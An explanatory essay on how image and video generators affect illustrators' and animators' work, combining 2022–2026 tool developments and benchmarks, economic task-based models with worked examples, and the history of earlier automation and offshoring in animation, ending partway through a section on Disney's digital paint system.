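# Illustrators and animators as an early test of how generative AI displaces labour

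## The work of illustrators and animators, and the tools that now do part of it

Illustrators draw pictures for books, games, advertisements and private buyers. Animators draw or pose characters frame by frame so that they appear to move. In 2022 both groups encountered image generators, which turn a written description into a finished picture. These are a form of generative AI, software that learns from very large numbers of existing works to produce new ones. Few skilled occupations had yet faced a machine that could attempt their central task. Economists have long theorized that when machines take over people's work, some workers lose orders, lower prices bring in new buyers, and new kinds of work may appear. They can now compare those theories with four years of records from art platforms, freelance marketplaces and studios.

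### How illustrators earn money

Artists earn money most directly from commissions, which are orders for new artwork made to the buyer's description. They take commissions through marketplaces such as Fiverr, VGen, Skeb and, in China, Mihuashi, or they post an offer on social media and settle the price by private message. Shen, Carrera and colleagues interviewed 17 members of a Chinese community that trades anime-style character pictures for *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026). Buyers there order portraits of fictional characters, often their own inventions, for a birthday or a profile picture, and artists with more followers can generally charge more. Ten of the 17 both bought and sold commissions, and eleven were students, so drawing is probably a side income for many of them. All 17 had taken part in disputes over suspected AI use, so they may not resemble the wider trade.

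An artist who licenses a picture keeps the copyright and sells permission for a stated use, such as one edition of a book in one country. Wider use costs more, and a popular picture can earn several fees. Artists also license stock images to a mass market. They upload pictures of common subjects to an agency such as Shutterstock or Adobe Stock, customers pay a small sum to download them, and the artist gets a share of each payment. Artists make these pictures without a commission, so they bear the risk that nobody will buy them.

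Other artists live on their followers. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, describe how this works on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art with more than 100 million registered users. An artist posts free pictures to gather an audience, then sells monthly subscriptions to extra works through Pixiv's own service, Fanbox, or through Patreon. The same audience sends paid requests and buys printed books. Pixiv keeps 10 percent of the subscriptions and requests that pass through it. An artist who loses viewers therefore loses future customers, even if no present order disappears. Most people who post there seem to earn little: only 2.3 percent of the illustrators active before October 2022 linked to a commercial website in most of their posts, against 9.4 percent of comic artists. (That count misses anyone who arranges sales privately.)

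Game companies, publishers and advertising agencies also employ illustrators on salaries, and the employer normally owns the pictures. Many of these staff are concept artists, who work out what the characters and places of a game or film should look like before anyone builds them. There is usually a record when a staff job ends, but not when a client never places a freelance order.

### From script to finished frame

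Animation divides the drawing among many more people. In hand-drawn television animation, a storyboard artist first draws the script as a series of rough panels, settling most of the acting and camera angles before the expensive work starts. Designers draw model sheets, which show each character from several sides and with several expressions, and decide how props and places will look. A layout artist then turns each storyboard panel into an exact plan of the shot, with the perspective and the positions of the camera and characters.

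Key animators next draw the main poses of each movement. For a shot of a girl looking up from a letter, they might draw the bowed head, the moment her eyes lift, and the raised face. An in-betweener makes the drawings that connect them. Film runs at 24 frames a second, and animators commonly hold each drawing for two or three frames, so a second of movement needs about eight to twelve drawings, most of them in-betweens. Painters colour the cleaned-up drawings and paint the backgrounds. Finally, a compositor layers characters, background, light and effects into one image and adds any camera movement.

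Computer animation replaces drawings with a jointed digital figure. Modellers and riggers build the figure, an animator sets its key poses, and software calculates the positions between them. The result is often so crude that the animator spends hours correcting it.

Contracts differ by production step and by country. Los Angeles studios typically employ storyboard artists and designers for the length of a season or a film, under an agreement with The Animation Guild, the local union of animation workers. Many writers work on the same terms, while others sell single scripts. The studios often send the key animation, in-betweening and colouring of a television series to subcontractors in countries such as South Korea. In Japan, studios hire many animators as freelancers and pay key animators by the shot and in-betweeners by the drawing. Key animators there often do the layout too. Colourists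 and compositors are more often employees of a studio or a specialist subcontractor.

### The tools from 2022 to late 2026

The first image generators good enough to worry professionals arrived within six months. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and at first admitted users only by invitation. Midjourney opened to the public in July. In August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, run at home and train further. On 3 October the American company Anlatan added an image generator to NovelAI, its writing service. Anlatan had adapted Stable Diffusion to anime and manga pictures and charged as little as $10 a month. Economists later used the launch as a natural experiment. NovelAI had by far the largest effect among anime artists. In July 2025 Kim and colleagues counted 359,701 Pixiv posts with a NovelAI tag, compared with 11,617 for Midjourney and 10,577 for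 DALL-E.

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a built-in image generator. Users could upload a photograph and ask for it in another style. Pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli spread so fast that OpenAI gained a million new users in one hour, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Image quality then rose quickly. The professional raters of *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) gave GPT Image 1, the version of that generator for software developers, 5.25 points out of 10, and gave its successors GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2 scores of 7.43 and 9.10. Use also grew. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that the company's tools were producing more than 3 billion images a week. Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported 4 billion and announced short looping animations.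 Kling AI announced a rival image model that month in *Meet Kling Image 4.0* (2026).

Several video models, which matter more to animators, came out in quick succession in the second half of 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), it makes clips of up to 30 seconds, twice the earlier limit, and can extend them to several minutes. A Chinese trade column, DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* (2026), dates Vidu Q4 Preview to 8 October and the full release of Kling 4.0 to 15 October. It lists Vidu Q4 Preview at prices from 0.09 yuan (about one US cent) per second of video. Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) announced Google's release on 5 November of a model with 15-second clips and a 30 percent lower price.

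### Keeping a character the same

Early image generators struggled to draw the same character twice. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text prompt. A second run with the same prompt starts from different noise and produces a different picture. Kim and colleagues show two images from a single prompt in which the clothing and the guitar's fittings differ. Such differences matter little in a stand-alone illustration, but a comic needs the same hair and coat in every panel. The difference shows in what people uploaded to Pixiv. In November 2022, AI had generated about 22 percent of new illustration posts there but only 4 percent of new comic posts.

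Users can now give the newest tools pictures of a character as well as a written description, much as a studio gives its animators a model sheet. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips at once, and ByteDance Seed says characters stay consistent when a user extends a video. OpenAI makes a similar claim about repeated edits to a single image.

Those are the sellers' descriptions, and outside tests found weaker results. The best systems can keep a lead character consistent through a short scene. In comparisons reported in *PersonaShot* (2026), Seedance kept faces and clothing the same across the cuts of a three-shot dialogue, while one competitor changed the characters' identities and another replaced a character with a vase. *AnimationBench* (2026) tested video models on animated characters, using an AI judge that answered questions such as whether the character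 still had a large round head with a dorsal fin. Seedance 2.0 had the top score for appearance, about 76 out of 100. No model scored above 64 for follow-through, the animator's term for hair and clothes that keep moving after the body stops. Both tests predate the autumn releases, but in mid-November DoNews still reported users' complaints that a lead's face changed from one shot to the next. It also described garbled Chinese lettering on signs, and retries that used up a hundred yuan after a handful of videos.

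Many of the remaining inconsistencies in AI-generated video involve details the prompt never mentioned. *UEC-Bench* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available video models, each of which made 200 multi-shot episodes. In one episode from StoryMem, the best of them, a man wore glasses in one shot but not two shots later. The prompts had not mentioned glasses, but a human artist who had drawn them once would keep drawing them. Compared with the model it builds on, StoryMem cut inconsistencies between shots by 74 percent for things the prompt named and by 51 percent for things it did not. The test included no leading commercial systems, which may do better.

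Still images show a similar limit under strict marking. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests image models on deliberately hard prompts, including comics whose characters must keep the same hats, clothes and rings in every panel. Google's Nano Banana Pro met every requirement in 24.4 percent of these consistency tasks, GPT-Image-2.5 in 9.8 percent and GPT-Image-1 in 2.6 percent. GPT-Image-2.5 rose to 27.2 percent when a language model rewrote the prompts first, so part of the failure seems to come from poor planning of the picture. The models worked from text alone, which is harder than working from a reference sheet.

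Video models also follow instructions poorly. *Beyond Coherence* (2026) documents failures such as missing or fragmented shots, gradual transitions that became plain cuts, and a Rubik's Cube that warped as it moved.

The consistency problem mostly disappears when people supply the character and the key poses. *Adaptive Interpolation-Synthesis for Motion In-Betweening on Keyframe-Based Animation* (2026) describes a model that predicts only the positions between an animator's key poses, so it doesn't generate the character's face or costume. Two professional animators completed the in-betweens for 70 seconds of animation in 289 minutes by hand, and in 83 minutes when they corrected the model's predictions. The sample is very small, but the gain is large, and it is in a step that the animation industry has traditionally given to beginners.

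### Why these workers count as an early test

Earlier digital tools, such as drawing tablets and paint software, made artists faster, but artists still did the drawing. The image generators of 2022 produced the picture itself, and they came out before ChatGPT, which was released at the end of November that year. Writers, programmers and office workers got comparable tools later, so artists have the longest record of how such tools affect work.

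Because illustrators often sell their work by the job, the effects of generative AI also show up early. A buyer who finds a generator good enough can simply stop placing orders, while a company replacing an employee has to reorganise the work and dismiss someone. Marketplaces also record the date and often the price of each job, which gives researchers monthly or even daily figures.

Because AI pictures are digital, they also avoid the delay of physical deployment. They reach buyers through the same websites as drawn ones, on the day someone makes them, whereas self-driving software first needs a lorry, a road and a permit.

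Animators fit this description less well than illustrators do. Many work on contracts that last a whole production, their pictures must match across thousands of frames, and usable video models came years after usable image models. Their union, The Animation Guild, set up a task force on AI before usable video models arrived, on 4 April 2023, six months after NovelAI's launch.

### Separating the effect of AI from everything else

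A fall in illustrators' orders after October 2022 could be due to AI, a weak economy or the end of a pandemic boom in online spending. To separate AI's effect from the others, many studies of artists use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Before a generator's launch, illustrators on some site receive 40 orders a month on average and comic artists 30. Afterwards illustrators receive 30 and comic artists 27. Illustrators have lost 10 orders, but comic artists, whose work the generator cannot yet do, have lost 3 as well. The method treats those 3 as the loss that would have happened anyway:

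(30 − 40) − (27 − 30) = −10 + 3 = −7

The estimated effect of the generator is a loss of 7 orders a month.

The result depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which means that without the generator, orders would have changed by the same amount in both groups, and illustrators would have gone from 40 orders to 37. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the generator, but they can check whether the two groups moved together before it launched. Kim and colleagues, who compare illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv, found no significant difference in the months before NovelAI's launch. A match beforehand makes the assumption more believable, but it cannot rule out another shock that hit only illustrators in the month of the launch.

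The generator must also not affect the comparison group. If it cost comic artists 1 of their 3 lost orders, the true loss to illustrators is 8, and the method understates it. If illustrators moved into comics and brought 1 extra order with them, the true loss is 6, and the method overstates it. Comic artists were a good comparison in the winter of 2022–23 because the tools of that time could not keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. They would be a weaker comparison for the tools of late 2026.

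## How task-based models predict job losses and gains

Researchers can estimate how many orders illustrators lost to an image generator by comparing them with comic artists, but that estimate alone gives no reason to expect the same loss in another trade or year. To predict losses more widely, economists use task-based models, which treat a job as a set of tasks that either people or machines do. An illustrator's tasks might include reading the client's brief, sketching a composition, drawing, colouring and making revisions. When a machine takes over one of these tasks, it changes the amount of work left for people, the price of the picture and the value of the other tasks.

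### Three effects on the demand for labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, place all the tasks of an industry on a line, ordered by how well people do them compared with machines. The line runs from N − 1 to N, so its length is always 1. Machines do the tasks below a point I and people do the tasks above it, which makes the human share of the tasks N − I. In the simplest case, where every task accounts for an equal share of costs, total pay is

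W = Y × (N − I)

Here W is the wage bill (the number of workers times their average pay) and Y is the value of what the industry produces. For small changes, with Δ meaning "the change in",

ΔW/W = ΔY/Y − ΔI/(N − I) + ΔN/(N − I)

The term ΔY/Y is the productivity effect. When production gets cheaper, buyers buy more, and the industry needs more of every task people still do. The ΔI term is the displacement effect, the loss when machines take over tasks. The ΔN term is the reinstatement effect, the gain when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. The full model also allows for spending that moves between industries and for how firms react to wage changes.

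Suppose an illustration business sells $100,000 of pictures a year and people do 80 percent of the tasks, so they earn $80,000. An image generator then takes over a quarter of their tasks, and their share drops to 60 percent. Sales must reach about $133,000 for the workers to earn $80,000 again. If new tasks such as repairing AI pictures lift their share to 65 percent, sales of about $123,000 are enough.

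Workers do worst when a machine is just good enough to take over a task but hardly cheaper than they are, because they lose the task and buyers save almost nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. Image generators seem to be much cheaper than the workers they replace. In *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) put the cost of an AI image between less than one rupee and about ten rupees, against 150 to 3,000 rupees for a comparable piece by an Indian designer. They warn that their sources are weak, and the figures leave out the time users spend on prompts and failed attempts, but the gap is so wide that these problems hardly matter.

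The formula describes total pay, so a loss can mean lower rates as well as fewer jobs. It also allows for tasks to be lost faster than new ones appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the size of each effect from American industry data. They found that over the three decades before their study, displacement had sped up while reinstatement and productivity growth had weakened.

### Why creative work looked safe

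The model needs a way to identify which tasks lie below the point I. For about twenty years, most economists used the one in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). The paper defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Its earliest example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard. Machines could therefore make pictures two centuries before Midjourney, but only after a person had specified the whole design.

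People do many other things without being able to state the rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and Autor and colleagues gave the examples of driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque. They called such tasks non-routine and wrote output as

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is non-routine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much non-routine work counts. Because L_R and C are added together, a computer can simply stand in for a routine worker, and routine pay falls along with the price of computing. L_N multiplies the rest, so cheap computing makes non-routine workers more productive. American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this well. From the 1970s routine work declined and non-routine analytic and interactive work grew, mainly in the industries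 that computerised fastest.

Autor and colleagues wrote that tasks demanding creativity "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization", and in a footnote they set neural networks aside because the technology had so far played little role. According to the literature review in Latif's *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (2026), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne later estimated the risk of computerisation for 702 occupations and also judged jobs that need creative or social intelligence more resilient.

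The forecast failed because it assumed that computers need written rules to do a task. Nobody can write down what makes a pose lively, but an image generator learns it from millions of finished pictures. In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) now treats this tacit knowledge as what separates AI from older computing.

In the 2003 formula, drawing has in effect moved out of L_N and into the bracket with C. The formula once implied rising pay for illustrators, but it now implies that the price of a drawing falls towards the price of a generated one wherever buyers regard the two as equal. Estimating how many buyers do requires evidence about customers, which the formula does not contain.

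### Demand decides whether employment grows

Workers can lose tasks and still end up with more work if customers buy enough more of what they produce. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) bases this argument on the history of American cotton, steel and cars. During the nineteenth century the output of each cotton worker rose nearly 30-fold, yet employment grew because people bought 100 times as much cloth. Later productivity gains reduced employment. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of that fall.

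Each worker makes A units, and competition pushes the price down to the labour cost of a unit, which is the wage divided by A. When A rises by 1 percent, the price falls by 1 percent and purchases rise by e percent, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Each unit also takes 1 percent less labour. Employment therefore changes by e − 1 percent, so it grows if e is above 1 and shrinks if e is below 1.

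Bessen's estimates show how far the elasticity fell in each industry:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen attributes the fall to the different uses people have for a product. A family will pay almost anything for its first set of clothes but buys curtains only when cloth is cheap. A price cut leads to many new purchases while many such uses are still too expensive, but to few once everyone has curtains. Bessen's model fits the data closely, though a flexible curve can be expected to fit series that trend for a century or more.

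Lower prices probably increase demand much more in some illustration markets than in others. A novel needs one cover no matter how little covers cost, but someone who plays tabletop games might buy one character portrait at $100 or ten at $20 each.

### A worked example

Suppose AI removes a share s of the hours an artist needs for each image. Each image now takes (1 − s) times the old hours. If the price follows labour cost, it falls by the same factor, and with a constant elasticity e buyers purchase (1 − s)^(−e) times as many images. Multiplying the two gives the change in total hours of human work:

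(1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−e) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

A market that buys 100 images a year at 10 hours each uses 1,000 hours of work. If AI halves the hours per image, s = 0.5.

| Elasticity e | Images bought | Hours of human work | Hours if half the buyers generate their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 707 (down 29%) | 354 |
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 (no change) | 500 |
| 2 | 400 | 2,000 (double) | 1,000 |

An illustrator's customers can use the same image generator the illustrator uses, whereas a cotton mill's customers could not buy a machine that made cloth at home for almost nothing. Bessen notes that his model holds only if the product has no close substitute, or if the substitute's price changes relatively little. The model also assumes that machines help workers without replacing them, because demand for a product creates no jobs once nobody is needed to make it. Bessen considers full replacement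 rare: of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, only elevator operators had disappeared by 2010 largely through automation. But a buyer who types a prompt instead of commissioning an illustration no longer needs an illustrator for that work.

If a share b of buyers does this, and those buyers would have bought as much as the others, the hours left for artists are

(1 − b) × (1 − s)^(1 − e)

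times the original number. The gain from cheaper images vanishes when this equals 1, which happens at

b = 1 − (1 − s)^(e − 1)

With s = 0.5 and e = 2, artists gain as long as fewer than half the buyers leave. With e = 1.5, they gain only if fewer than 29 percent leave. With e at 1 or below, artists don't gain even if every buyer stays, and each buyer who leaves makes them worse off.

A better tool makes both the predicted gains and the predicted losses larger. At s = 0.9, an elasticity of 2 gives artists ten times their original hours, and an elasticity of 0.5 leaves them with 32 percent. The large gains are doubtful, though, because at s = 0.99 and e = 2 the formula implies that customers would buy 10,000 times as many pictures, more than they would have time to look at. Demand would become saturated long before that, as it did for cotton, and e would fall.

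The parameters b and e are also not really independent. A high elasticity means that many people want pictures but find them too expensive. Those people seem the most likely to settle for a generator that costs a few cents, so the buyers who would have increased demand for artists' work may be the first to switch to generators. If so, the buyers who remain care less about price, and demand for artists' work is less elastic than demand for pictures in general.

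Two other assumptions could fail in practice. Artists might keep their old prices, at least for a while. Buyers would then buy no more than before, so hours would fall by the full share s, and each artist who kept the same clients would earn more per hour. The formula also adds up the hours of all artists. If cheap tools bring newcomers into the market, total hours can rise while an incumbent (an artist active before the tool arrived) loses half of their own hours.

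### When the remaining tasks gain value

The example has so far assumed that an hour of drawing and an hour of planning are interchangeable. If they aren't, workers have a second way to gain. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that people whose jobs were 90 percent automated would all do the other 10 percent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans examines when that makes a job better rather than just smaller.

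The optimistic case comes from bottleneck models, in which poor work on one task spoils the whole product. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), named after the faulty seals that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, models output by multiplying together the quality of every task. Extra quantity therefore cannot make up for poor quality, so two mediocre advertising copywriters cannot replace a good one. Kremer also uses the example of Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt finished the face and hands. The best worker takes the last stage because a mistake there ruins the most work.

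Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the algebra. A job has n tasks and the worker has h hours, split evenly. Each hour adds an amount a to the quality of a task, so before automation the output is

(a × h/n)^n

A machine then takes over k of the tasks at quality θ, and the worker spreads the same h hours over the n − k tasks that remain:

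θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose an illustrator has eight hours for a picture that involves four tasks, which are interpreting the brief, composition, drawing and colouring. Each hour spent on a task adds 0.25 to its quality, up to a maximum of 1, and output is the product of the four qualities. Two hours per task gives each a quality of 0.5 and an output of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. If a generator does the drawing and colouring, also at 0.5, the illustrator can spend four hours each on the brief and the composition and bring both to 1. Output then rises to 0.25, four times as much. A worse generator would still raise output above 0.0625 if its quality were above 0.25, but at a quality of 0.2 output would fall to 0.04.

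The example depends heavily on the assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality. Some tasks are like that, but an illustrator who understands a brief after one hour gains little from studying it for three more. Higher output per worker also does not guarantee more jobs. Imas describes a calculator factory whose ten employees become ten times as productive. If customers want no more calculators than before, nine of the ten lose their jobs, though the one who stays may well earn more.

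Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a less extreme version called weak-link production. It rests on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output can never exceed that of the scarcest task. With two tasks, Y₁ and Y₂, and σ = 0.5, their formula reduces to

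Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

Suppose an animation studio has 10 units of drawing and 10 units of direction, which covers storyboards, design and checking, and produces 5 units of output. If AI multiplies the drawing by ten, output rises only to 9.1, and even unlimited drawing could not bring it above 10. If each task earns what it adds to output, direction's share of the studio's income rises from 50 to 91 percent because direction is now the scarce task. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another like this.

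### How a bottleneck disappears

People earn this premium only while buyers need them. That need could end in several ways, one of which is that machines learn the remaining tasks. In his slides, Autor asks whether anyone would miss us if we all stayed at home today. While human work is a bottleneck, its value rises as machines produce more, but once machines can do every task, it is worth only as much as the computing it saves.

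Buyers may also stop caring about a task, such as checking that characters stay consistent. A comic's publisher needs someone to do this, which makes that person a bottleneck, but someone who wants a single profile picture can use a cheap one that no person has checked.

Having many tasks therefore protects a freelance illustrator less than it protects an employee. Imas argues that jobs with few tasks are the most at risk, because a firm that automates the last task saves the whole salary. An in-betweener's job is close to a single task. A freelance illustrator does many tasks, but the customer buys only the finished picture and can replace all those tasks at once by accepting a generated one. In the worked example, b is the share of customers who do this, so an artist's remaining tasks can gain value only among the other customers, 1 − b.

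The order of the steps also affects which ones a studio automates. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence in which AI can run several neighbouring steps without a break. A firm may then automate a step that people do relatively better. For instance, a studio that uses AI for in-betweening and compositing might also use it for the colouring that comes between them, even if its colourists were better, because passing each frame to a person and back would cost more than the loss of quality.

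Employers can also reorganise jobs around the tasks that AI has not automated. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) models a labour market in which a job's wage reflects its most expert task. A studio that has a key animator tidy up AI frames therefore pays key-animation rates for that work. This gives it a reason to hand the tidying to someone on a lower wage, unless that person would need too long to work out what the animator intended. The bottleneck task may then pay well but employ very few people.

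Pay gains from partial automation can end suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so firms may adopt several tools at once even when the tools improve gradually. An artist's pay could rise for years as AI takes over the surrounding work, then drop when AI takes over the rest, so rising pay today is weak evidence about later pay.

### Four predictions to test

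Together the models yield four predictions that records of artists' work can contradict.

1. Cheaper pictures create more human work only if demand grows enough, which means enough to outweigh the buyers who generate their own. Paid hours that rose in a market where purchases barely responded to lower prices would count against this. So would paid hours that fell where purchases grew faster than prices dropped and few buyers left. Counts of generated images are no test, since most of the billions that people make each week would never have been commissions.

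2. The tasks left to people gain value only while buyers cannot do without them. The prediction is in trouble if rates for design, direction or checking fall where clients still insist on a person and no rush of new competitors explains the drop. It is also in trouble if those rates hold up long after clients have begun to accept work that no person has touched.

3. New tasks absorb displaced workers. This asks more than Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula does, because the formula would balance if studios dismissed illustrators and hired programmers on the same total pay. The evidence against it would be new work, such as repairing AI images, that offers far fewer hours than artists lost or goes mostly to people who never drew for a living.

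4. Automating the expert part of a job lowers pay but opens entry, as David Autor and Neil Thompson's model of expertise implies. If AI takes over skilled drawing and the number of newcomers falls along with pay, the prediction fails, provided total orders held steady. A collapse in orders would drive both down whatever happened to the skill the job requires.

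## Earlier technological changes in animation and illustration

American animators went through five large changes in production before image generators arrived, and optimists about AI often cite the outcome. Ted Sarandos, co-chief executive of Netflix, argued in remarks reported in *Ted Sarandos on AI* that computer animation made films better without making them cheaper, and that more people now work in animation "than ever in history". He may well be right about the total, but it doesn't show that technology caused the growth, or that the people who lost their work got any of the new jobs.

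Employment figures for animators are patchy. American job statistics had no separate category for them until about 2000, so the longest record is the membership of The Animation Guild, the Los Angeles union formerly called the Motion Picture Screen Cartoonists. That record leaves out workers at non-union studios and foreign subcontractors.

### Hand inking and the Xerox machine

In the cartoon studios of the 1930s to 1950s, an inker traced each finished pencil drawing onto a transparent sheet called a cel, and a painter coloured the back of it. Almost all of these workers were women. According to *Coloring the Kingdom* (Zohn, 2010), Disney's trainees worked unpaid for five months, and one inker recalled that the studio hired only three of the 60 people in her class. Pay started at $16 a week, and in 1941 new inkers and painters earned $18, when top animators earned $300. Inking took about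 five years to master. The women averaged eight to ten cels an hour, so 100 of them could finish less than a minute of film in a day. By the 1950s more than 200 people worked in Disney's ink and paint department, according to Vargas in *At the Helm of Ink & Paint*.

Disney then adapted the photocopier to print pencil drawings straight onto cels. According to the Walt Disney Family Museum's *The Making and Impact of One Hundred and One Dalmatians*, the studio tried the process on a few scenes of *Sleeping Beauty* (1959) and on a short film before using it for the whole of *One Hundred and One Dalmatians* (1961), which had many spots to trace. The process eliminated almost all of the inkers' work but left the painters' work unchanged.

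Cartoon Research's *In Her Own Words* (Korkis, 2019) quotes Phyllis Craig, who had done both jobs, as saying that Disney laid off all but two or three inkers. Disney offered the others places on the Xerox crew, which they saw as production-line work, or in painting, which ranked below inking. Joyce Carlson, an inker for 16 years, refused to paint, and in 1962 she became a model maker for Disney's theme-park designers. She told an interviewer in the same piece that former Disney inkers could always get work from outside inking services. Vargas, writing for the company's archives, gives a milder account in which some inkers stayed and others retrained or moved to other jobs. Both accounts could be true if Disney dismissed the inkers and then took some back, but nobody seems to have recorded how many. Craig and Carlson had long careers afterwards, which is probably why interviewers sought them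 out, so they may have been luckier than most.

Disney's animation staff shrank mainly because *Sleeping Beauty* lost money, not because of the photocopier. The Vintage News (2021) reports that the staff fell from 551 to 75 after the film, which cost $6 million and took $5 million at the box office. The studio lost 476 people, far more than it had inkers. Smithsonian Magazine's *How One Hundred and One Dalmatians Saved Disney* explains that the art director Ken Anderson suggested the Xerox process to save money while the company was discussing whether to close the animation studio. The film's failure therefore led to both the layoffs and the adoption of the machine. By making features affordable again, xerography may have saved the jobs of painters and animators. Even so, Disney had only 125 animation employees in 1985, a quarter of a century later.

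### Cheaper cartoons for television

William Hanna and Joseph Barbera made the Tom and Jerry cartoons for the film studio MGM until 1957, when MGM stopped making new ones and the animators lost their jobs. Barbera recalled in the Los Angeles Times article *Saturday Morning Turf Now Being Invaded* (1985) that, by MGM's calculation, re-releasing old cartoons would earn almost 90 percent as much as making new ones.

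Their new company, Hanna-Barbera, sold its first five-minute television cartoons for $2,700 each. MGM had spent $45,000 to $65,000 on a cartoon of that length. To meet the new price, the partners used limited animation, in which a character's body stays still while the mouth or an arm moves, and walks and backgrounds are reused. Barbera remembered using 800 or 900 drawings for each cartoon instead of 26,000. (Five minutes of film has only 7,200 frames, so the larger number presumably includes rough sketches and separate drawings for each character.) The studio left out most of the drawing rather than mechanising it, and each minute of film needed far fewer animators, in-betweeners, inkers and painters.

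There seems to be no count of how many people this put out of work, or of total employment before and after. Each cartoon now needed about one-thirtieth as many drawings, so by a rough calculation the industry had to sell 30 times as much animation to make up for the lost work. The MGM unit made five or six cartoons a year, which took 130,000 to 156,000 drawings. One season of 24 half-hour episodes, such as the original run of *The Jetsons*, contains about as much film as 120 five-minute cartoons, so it would need about 100,000 drawings at the new rate. Two such series a year would have been enough to replace the unit's lost drawing work, and Hanna-Barbera had made more than 250 series by 1985.

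This fits the prediction that cheaper pictures create more human work if demand grows enough. But the demand came from television networks, which had hours of children's programming to fill and advertisers to pay for it. Nobody else would have bought 30 times as many cartoons, and the networks could afford them only because limited animation cost less than full animation. Barbera said of full animation that "no one will put up the money for it".

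Some of the new work went to people who had lost their earlier jobs, including Hanna and Barbera themselves and Zohn's aunt, Rae Medby McSpadden. McSpadden had inked *Snow White* at Disney and later inked for Hanna-Barbera at a desk in her kitchen pantry, because the company let mothers take work home.

### Painting and in-betweening move abroad

Sending work abroad displaces local workers in the same way as new technology. By 1978 Hanna-Barbera was doing about three-quarters of its production outside its own studio. In the mid-1980s its Los Angeles staff designed the characters and drew the key poses, and partner studios in Australia and Taipei did the rest. Bud Hester, the union's business representative, blamed limited animation for starting the race to cut costs that sent work abroad. He also complained that if the work had stayed, the union could have trained and promoted people at home,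 as in-betweening had long been a beginner's job.

The union went on strike over subcontracting abroad in August 1979. The studios had autumn shows to deliver and gave way after ten days, according to Animation World Network's *The Animation Guild Celebrates 70th Anniversary*. They accepted a "runaway clause", which required them to guarantee a level of local employment before subcontracting abroad. Some then cut their local staff, which let them claim that they lacked the capacity to do the work at home.

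In 1982 the studios refused to renew the clause and the union struck again, this time for ten weeks. Hulett gives a first-hand account in *Mouse in Transition* from the Disney picket line, where most of the painters were young women. Television artists secretly drew storyboards at home for the studios they were picketing. Ninety-six Disney artists resigned from the union and went back to work two days before it called off the strike with nothing gained. Afterwards, according to The Animation Guild's *The ’50s through the ’90s*, the studios sent almost all television animation, inking and painting overseas.

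Union membership fell from a record 2,079 in 1979 to 866 after the second strike and 800 in 1987. The decline somewhat overstates the job losses, because some members, including 96 at Disney, left the union and kept working. Nobody seems to have counted the losses task by task. Many of the lost jobs moved to South Korea and Taiwan, so world employment in animation may have risen while it fell sharply in Los Angeles.

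The work that stayed in Los Angeles was mostly planning. The Animation Guild's *Women in Animation Now* (2015) lists about four times as many storyboard artists as animators. Studios that subcontract also need some people at home to prepare the work. For example, timing directors mark the frame on which each action happens so that a studio abroad can follow the plan, but there were only about 40 of them.

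### Digital paint at Disney

Disney continued to paint its feature films in California after 1982, until a computer system ended that work. *When Disney Went Digital*, by Animation Obsessive, traces the system to a 1986 deal between Disney and Pixar, then newly spun off from Lucasfilm. With the Computer Animation Production System, or CAPS, staff scanned each pencil drawing, coloured it on a screen and combined the layers in software, which made both the painted cel and the Xerox copy unnecessary. Disney first used CAPS for a single scene of *The Little Mermaid* in 1989, and a year later made all of *The Rescuers Down Under* with it, according to History of CG's *People Behind the Pixels*.

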